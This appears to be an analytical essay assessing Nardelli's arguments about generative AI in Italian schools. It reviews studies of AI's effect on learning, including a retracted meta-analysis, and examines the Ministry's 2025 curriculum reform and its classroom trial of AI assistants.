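Nardelli opens the June article with two studies of adults that he calls "experimental evidence", though neither is an experiment. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is an online survey that collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in office and professional jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The researchers did not test whether anyone's ability had declined.

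*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) used surveys and interviews with 666 people, whom Nardelli describes as UK residents aged 17 and over, to look for correlations between AI use and critical thinking. According to PsyPost, critical thinking was measured with both self-assessments and performance tests. A correlation alone can't show whether AI use weakens critical thinking or people who dislike thinking hard use AI more.

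Nardelli connects the survey of workers with the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in the early 1980s. When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, people are left to handle the exceptions. This takes judgement that they used to maintain by doing the routine work, so automation makes them worse at the work they still have to do. Bastani and colleagues give the example of the US aviation authority, which advised pilots to use the autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. Nardelli fears that pupils, unlike pilots who have lost practice, may never acquire the relevant skill at all.

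In their experiment, *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding but gave weaker arguments for their recommendations. According to PsyPost, the task lasted only 20 minutes. The experiment also compared two digital tools, so it offers little guidance on whether pupils should read a book instead.

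Of the five studies, only the mathematics experiment clearly involved school pupils, all in upper secondary school, though Gerlich's survey may have included some 17-year-olds. None of the evidence comes from the first cycle (roughly ages 6 to 14), where Nardelli wants the most caution. Younger children may well be at greater risk, but he is extrapolating from studies of older people.

### A retracted study and the trials that found gains

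The June article ends with a warning about a favourable study that did not hold up. In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. They reported an effect on learning performance of g = 0.867, where g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect that large would lift an average student above about 80% of the comparison group.

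The journal retracted the article on 22 April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis. The retraction notice, which De Martin forwarded to the Nexa mailing list in *Retraction Note* (2026), credits Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic with raising the concerns and adds that the original authors did not respond. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, the two critics had reported numerous errors in the data extracted from the 51 studies. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they also found that the analysis included a study that had already been retracted, and that the article's own chart implied an effect of about 0.5.

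The 0.867 figure is therefore worthless as evidence, but its retraction does not show that ChatGPT harms learning or has no effect on it. The 0.5 figure is not a sound replacement either, because it comes from the same faulty collection. Nardelli uses the episode fairly, as an example of how slowly research reaches firm conclusions. But the retracted study is the only favourable one on learning that he mentions, so a reader might suppose that all the favourable evidence had been discredited.

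Several of the trials that Aysa Fan reviews found gains. In Contractor and Reyes's trial of 211 people, those who had access to an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, and they kept most of that gain a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost theirs once they no longer had it. In Kumar and colleagues' 968-person trial of empathic communication, participants practised and an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures. This use of AI resembles the homework feedback that Nardelli rejects, because people did the exercise themselves and the AI commented on it.

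Other trials in the same review support him. In experiments with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that people who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse once they lost access to it. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. On the Nexa list in May 2026, Nardelli also quoted a four-month study in which language model users did worse than a "Brain-only" group.

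The pattern fits Nardelli's comparison with learning to walk, because people generally learned more when they did the thinking than when the tool did it. Researchers have assigned people at random to different tools, but not to different ways of thinking while using them, so Aysa Fan calls this explanation strong and consistent but not yet established. In a 2026 meta-analysis in mathematics education, Strohmaier and colleagues estimate the average effect at 0.42, with a range of 0.13 to 0.72, but they warn of substantial publication bias, which means that favourable results are published more often.

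Two newer experiments changed how pupils practised with an AI tutor. In the Mack Institute interview *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, the researchers say that students who received a personalised sequence of questions scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. By some estimates that equals six to nine months of extra learning, though Bastani says the gain is hard to convert precisely into months. Both groups had the same tutor, so the gain came from the choice of questions, although the gentic.news report *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* credits the tutor. The trial does not show whether students would have learned less with no AI.

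Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a rule that students must get three answers in a row right. The rule alone did not improve results on a later test. Results were more encouraging when the researchers built AI help into the routine, but the gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the students had practised.

### Screens before ChatGPT

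In his April 2026 article, Nardelli draws on much older and broader evidence. Horvath, the neuroscientist whose point about calculators Nardelli borrowed, testified to a US Senate committee on 15 January 2026 that young people's cognitive development in rich countries stopped improving in the mid-2000s. As Nardelli reports, Horvath used international tests of reading, mathematics and science to show that pupils with more daily exposure to digital tools score lower. He also examined nearly 400 meta-analyses, covering more than 21,000 studies, and found that most digital tools achieved less than normal classroom teaching.

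Nardelli grants that correlation is not causation, but he finds it hard to name any cause of the decline other than the spread of digital technology in schools. Other possible causes include phone use outside school and the closures during the pandemic. Schools may also give weaker pupils more time on remedial software, which would make screens look harmful even if they helped. The decline began in the mid-2000s, long before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have caused it.

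Horvath's evidence is about screens in general. The exception is adaptive exercises for basic skills and targeted remedial work, where digital tools came closest to significant results. An AI tutor that sets mathematics problems and gives hints is more like those exercises than like a tablet on which a pupil flicks between videos.

### From full development to constrained tools

In March 2023 Nardelli wrote that letting children use generative AI "before their full development" would impair their cognitive growth, though he thought it could be used at university and at work. Taken literally, his position would bar every school pupil from using it, but within a year he had accepted guided use in class.

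In June 2026 he repeated the sentence from 2023 without retracting it. But he also compared generative AI to a knife, which can be used for attack, defence or useful work, and accepted constrained tools in the classroom. Unlike the electric car in his earlier comparison, a knife does good or harm depending on how someone uses it. Nardelli does not say that he has changed his mind, and he still thinks pupils must do the work themselves. In practice, though, whether he accepts AI in the classroom now depends less on the pupil's development and more on the tool's design. The mathematics experiment, which he cites just before reaching this view, is probably part of the reason.

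That experiment gives schools a better reason to permit a constrained tool than to buy one, because pupils who used it came to no measurable harm but did no better on the exam than pupils with a textbook. A tool can also be too constrained. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Aysa Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues found that the odds of a student revising work were about three times higher after direct feedback than after prompts to reflect. Beginners often could not act on the prompts, so a tool that only responds with questions may leave a weak pupil stuck.

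Nardelli doubts that constrained tools would work at home because pupils would need the self-discipline not to get the complete answer from their phones when they are stuck. Even in class, the Turkish school had to work hard to keep pupils on the tutor. The laptops opened directly on it, and a teacher and another member of staff watched to make sure that nobody opened another website. ChatGPT has a study mode meant to encourage understanding, but a pupil who wants the answer can choose not to use it.

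There is some evidence that many students use AI as a shortcut. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Rismanchian and colleagues, examines 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. The education think tank FutureEd describes it as a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests. The study was not a randomised trial, but its findings are what one would expect if Nardelli were right.

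Nardelli still goes too far if he means that every pupil will take the shortcut. Anthropic's researchers sorted engineers by how they used the assistant, and half of those sorted used it in ways associated with good scores, even though it would have written all their code and the researchers had encouraged them to work fast. A fifteen-year-old finishing homework at nine in the evening is probably less likely than these engineers to ask for an explanation.

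Nardelli's other worry about constrained tools is how much material teachers would have to prepare, which can be roughly estimated from the Turkish experiment. It used 57 practice problems across three grades to cover 15% of a semester's curriculum. At that rate, a full semester would need about 380, each with a solution and a list of common mistakes. But one group can prepare the material for many schools, and a current model would seldom need to be given the solution. Bastani says the personalised questions in the newer trial did not add to teachers' workload.

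Teachers could also have AI write the hints, which Nardelli's advice would allow as long as they reviewed them. FutureEd describes an experiment that Sungu and colleagues ran with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey and reported in a draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu suspects that teachers used AI to replace their own work, "with very minimal interaction", and that the material was not good enough. If he is right, they were skipping the review that Nardelli's advice requires.

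## The Ministry's curriculum reform and its AI programme

The Ministry has recently acted on both of Nardelli's subjects, informatics and generative AI. He helped write the new National Curriculum Guidelines, which bring informatics into the first cycle. The Ministry's separate AI programme consists mainly of a classroom trial of AI assistants and a set of guidelines for schools. Nardelli does not discuss the AI programme in his articles on the curriculum reform.

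### From the March draft to the Official Gazette

The new Guidelines replace a text from 2012. The Ministry published a first draft on 11 March 2025, and schools could comment on it through a questionnaire until 17 April. The Ministry sent a new draft to the Higher Council of Public Education in June, according to Eurydice (2025), the European Union's information network on education systems. A further version followed on 7 July, and at the end of August it went to the Council of State, which advises the government on draft regulations.

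In its interim opinion of 17 September, the Consiglio di Stato (2025) asked for more information before it would decide. It found the Ministry's analysis of the reform's likely effects inadequate in many respects, and doubted whether schools would have the means to reach some of the goals. The Ministry sent an amended text in October. In November the Council gave an opinion that was favourable "within the limits" of its reasoning, which included many pages of criticism. Valditara signed the decree on 9 December, and the text appeared in the Official Gazette on 27 January 2026.

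The Ministero dell'istruzione e del merito's *Decreto 9 dicembre 2025, n. 221* (2025) lists the people who worked on each subject. Nardelli was one of 22 experts on mathematics, science and technology, under the mathematician Vincenzo Vespri, and the only one with the title of professor of informatics. He therefore had a real part in the text but can't be held responsible for every sentence.

### Informatics inside two other subjects

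The decree also does not include informatics in its list of first-cycle subjects. Informatics has no hours of its own, and the weekly timetable is unchanged. Nardelli explains that a separate subject would have needed a more complex legislative process. The drafters instead put the abstract, conceptual parts of informatics into Mathematics and the concrete, applied parts into Technology. In lower secondary school, the technology teacher does most of the informatics teaching and the mathematics teacher helps.

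In *Algoritmi, dati, programmi*, Lonati (2025) groups the content under three themes: data and information, algorithms, and programming. By the end of the third year of primary school, pupils should be able to describe an everyday activity in precise steps, write simple programs and correct them. Two years later, their programs should repeat instructions, choose between cases and react to events. By the end of lower secondary school, they should use variables and find errors in a program by following it step by step and noting each variable's value.

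An invented example shows how much a teacher needs to know for this. A pupil writes a program to average the marks 6, 7, 8 and 5. The program should set a total to zero, add each mark in turn and divide the total by four, but the pupil mistakenly sets the total to zero inside the part that repeats.

| Mark added | Total in a correct program | Total in the pupil's program |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
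| 7 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 | 21 | 8 |
| 5 | 26 | 5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 1.25 |

Any teacher can see that 1.25 is wrong, because it is lower than every mark. But a teacher who has never programmed may not think to write out the third column with the pupil to show that the total starts again each time. It is easier to give the pupil a correct program to copy, which ChatGPT can also do.

The order of topics fits Nardelli's view that informatics should come before explanations of AI. By the end of primary school, pupils should know about repetition and frequencies and be able to judge which of two events is more likely. A class needs little more than this to build a table of word pairs and use it to predict the next word.

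The Mathematics chapter's definition of informatics is less useful for explaining AI. It describes a computing device as doing no more than mechanically carrying out a procedure that people have designed. This is true of the program that averages marks. People also design a language model's training, but nobody chooses the billions of values it produces. A pupil who has learned only this definition will still need a teacher to explain where those values come from.

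### Uncritical acceptance of digital change

The Ministry had told the Council of State that the new emphasis on science, technology and computational thinking would prepare citizens to deal with the ecological and digital transitions. In its November opinion, the Council objected that this approach seemed to encourage an "implicit and uncritical acceptance" of these changes as inevitable in their present form (Consiglio di Stato, 2025). It wanted teachers to present them as an open problem, with disputed social and economic costs, before treating them as a fact pupils must adapt to.

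Nardelli (2025), in *Informatics in schools*, replied that he understood the caution but that the Guidelines proposed nothing of the kind. He quoted passages in which pupils move from operating devices to reflecting on the social impact of technology. He pointed out that in the Technology chapter pupils also study how mass data collection affects society and how to prevent digital systems from becoming "tools of exclusion or oppression".

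Nardelli's quotations answer part of the objection. The Council was commenting on the Ministry's table summarising the changes, but Nardelli quoted the Guidelines themselves, which contain more criticism of technology than the summary. However, the passages he chose describe the general purpose of the teaching. The specific informatics objectives in the Mathematics chapter, which teachers will use to plan lessons and give marks, are all about data, algorithms and programs. A mathematics teacher could meet them all without discussing whether a hospital or a court ought to use a particular system. Whether pupils hear the criticism will depend largely on the technology teacher.

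The Council also called the automatic processing of information a "mere tool" that makes traditionally learned knowledge even more necessary, because people need such knowledge to check the results. Nardelli did not address this remark. He would hardly accept "mere tool" as a description of his science, but the rest of the remark is very close to his own reason for keeping beginners from relying on generative AI.

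### Who will teach it

The subtitle of Nardelli's article on the Council's opinion is "we're there ... almost", where "almost" refers to the teachers. He wrote that no current teachers had studied informatics at school or university, apart from those in a few specialised upper secondary courses. Primary teachers did study mathematics for thirteen years at school, even though they are not mathematicians. In February 2026 he made the weaker claim that most teachers had never studied informatics. This is easier to defend, because some technology teachers have engineering degrees and will have done some programming.

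Nardelli's main evidence comes from England, through Simon Peyton Jones, who led the introduction of computing in English schools. At a conference in Rome in October 2023, Peyton Jones warned that adding the subject without well-prepared teachers could do harm. England made computing compulsory in 2014. By 2017, according to Nardelli, the authorities had to acknowledge that much of the new curriculum was not being taught, because too few teachers could teach it. In November 2018 the government allocated £82 million over four years to train them through a National Centre for Computing Education. The centre opened in 2019, and the government has renewed its funding ever since, most recently in 2025.

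The £82 million comes to about £1,000 a year for each of England's roughly 20,000 state schools. That is not much for a wealthy country, but it is more than the Italian decree provides, since article 5 rules out any new or greater cost to public finances. The English case supports Nardelli's diagnosis better than his remedy, because he reports that the government kept paying for the centre but not whether pupils learned more informatics as a result.

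Italy could also have used the European Union's recovery funds to build an efficient system for training informatics teachers, but Nardelli writes that organisational problems and lack of time prevented this. He doesn't say how much money was available for it or what the Ministry did with the money instead, so it is hard to judge how good an opportunity Italy missed.

The shortage will be worst at the start. The Ministero dell'istruzione e del merito (2026) told schools in a note on 12 March that the new Guidelines apply from 2026-27 to the first year of both primary and lower secondary school, and then move up one year at a time. Pupils who entered lower secondary school in September 2026 may therefore have done no informatics at primary school. The Ministry tells schools to spread the missing primary objectives over the three years of lower secondary school, on top of the new ones.

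The note mentions only that year's pupils, but the problem will last longer. The first children to follow the new primary programme from the beginning will not reach lower secondary school until September 2031. Until then, five successive intakes will need to cover up to eight years of informatics in three years, taught largely by technology teachers who have had the least time to prepare.

The Ministry promised further notes about training courses for heads and teachers, to begin in 2025-26 and continue the following year. It was more specific about Latin, which the reform introduces as an option in lower secondary school. A school with no qualified Latin teacher may make an agreement with an upper secondary school that teaches the language. The note includes no such arrangement for informatics, although some technical institutes have informatics teachers. A technology teacher could learn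 a good deal by sharing lessons with one of them, though borrowing these teachers would not by itself train anyone.

Nardelli expects the reform to take at least a decade to become fully operational, and he calls for support from all parties. He thanked the minister and the administration for making it possible. He helped write the reform and supports it, but he fears that the government will not pay for what it has adopted.

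### AI assistants in the classroom

Valditara launched the trial of AI assistants in the 2024-25 school year. It covers four regions, but accounts differ on whether it involves 15 classes or 15 schools. INVALSI, the national institute that runs Italy's standardised school tests, is responsible for evaluating it. Valditara argues that an assistant can help personalise teaching by showing the teacher where each pupil is struggling and suggesting suitable exercises, which one adult with 25 pupils has little time to do.

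The same idea appears in the new National Curriculum Guidelines. According to their introduction to mathematics, science and technology, AI-based environments can "facilitate and personalise" the teaching of mathematics and science and help teachers make well-aimed decisions. Nardelli's sub-commission worked on this part of the text, but he does not mention the sentence in his articles on the reform, so it should not be counted as his opinion.

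Personalisation is a plausible use of AI, and the experiment abroad with personalised sequences of questions gives Valditara some support. Whether the Italian trial can add much depends on its size. Suppose that INVALSI compares 15 classes that have assistants with 15 similar classes that do not. The smallest effect it could detect reliably, in standard deviations, is roughly

2.8 × √[(2 / J) × (r + (1 − r) / n)]

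J is the number of classes on each side, n is the number of pupils per class and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. With 15 classes of 20 pupils on each side and r at 0.2, the result is 0.50. If earlier test scores accounted for half of the variation, the result would fall to about 0.35.

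The harm from the unrestricted tool in the Turkish experiment was about 0.19. An Italian trial of this size could easily miss a harm or benefit that large, and detecting it would take about 50 classes on each side, even with the earlier scores. Testing several classes in each of fifteen schools would give a more precise result than testing fifteen classes. A finding of "no significant difference" from the smaller version would be a poor reason either to extend the assistants to every school or to abandon them.

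Outside the trial, the Ministry's 2025 AI Guidelines, attached to a decree of 9 August 2025, allow any school to adopt AI tools within European law on data protection and AI. Each school remains responsible for the tools it chooses and for its pupils' data. In his blog posts from February to April 2026, Nardelli does not respond to the trial or to these guidelines. In the last post, he argues against most digital teaching tools but makes an exception for adaptive exercises and remedial work, which might cover an assistant that sets exercises for a struggling pupil.

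### Nardelli's conditions and the Ministry's rules

In 2023 and 2024 Nardelli said that the use of generative AI in schools lacked, among other things, public oversight, ethical evaluation and attention to pupils' age. The following comparison with the Ministry's rules is not his.

The Technology chapter of the National Curriculum Guidelines comes closest to addressing oversight, stating that "human beings must retain control over decisions based on computer systems". The principle applies to decisions with a significant impact on people, and Nardelli quotes it with approval. But it guides what pupils learn about technology, not who owns the AI assistants they use or who may inspect them. The 2025 AI Guidelines require schools to choose AI systems carefully. A head teacher can read a contract and refuse a bad one, but cannot examine a model's training data. Nardelli's condition requires an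 outside body that can examine that data for all schools.

Personalisation makes data harder to protect. An assistant needs a record of a pupil's earlier exercises to choose the next one, including the mistakes and perhaps the time each answer took. A longer record is likely to improve the choice, but it would also reveal more about the child if it were leaked or sold. The curriculum includes lessons on "the value of data", which will help pupils understand this risk but not avoid it when their teacher assigns the tool. Data protection law gives them more protection, because it requires the school to have a lawful purpose and keep no more data than it needs. Schools could also replace names with codes and delete the records every summer, if they accept that the assistant will have no record of its pupils in September.

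Nardelli's call for an ethical evaluation has been only partly met. The law requires an assessment of the risks to personal data before the riskier uses, which can protect children's privacy but does not establish whether they will learn less. INVALSI's evaluation can address learning, but it comes after pupils have used the assistants. Nardelli's own classroom research needed an ethics committee's approval before it began. For a trial in a few classes, the Ministry could require the same approval at little expense.

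The Ministry's rules and Nardelli's views differ most on age. The Ministry's sentence about personalising mathematics and science covers the whole first cycle, from the age of six, and sets no age condition. Italy's law on AI, number 132 of September 2025, requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 uses AI, which gives families a say but does not make a young child any readier to use it.

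Other parts of the reform are close to Nardelli's thinking about age and practice. The Ministry's March note lists handwriting and summarising among the exercises that schools should strengthen. The Mathematics chapter's approach to the calculator is also much like his. By the end of the third year, pupils should do simple sums and explain how they did them. Choosing whether to work in their heads, on paper or with a calculator is an objective only for the fifth year, when they should also perform all four operations with confidence. The Ministry could apply the same rule to AI assistants and let pupils use one for a task once they can do it unaided.
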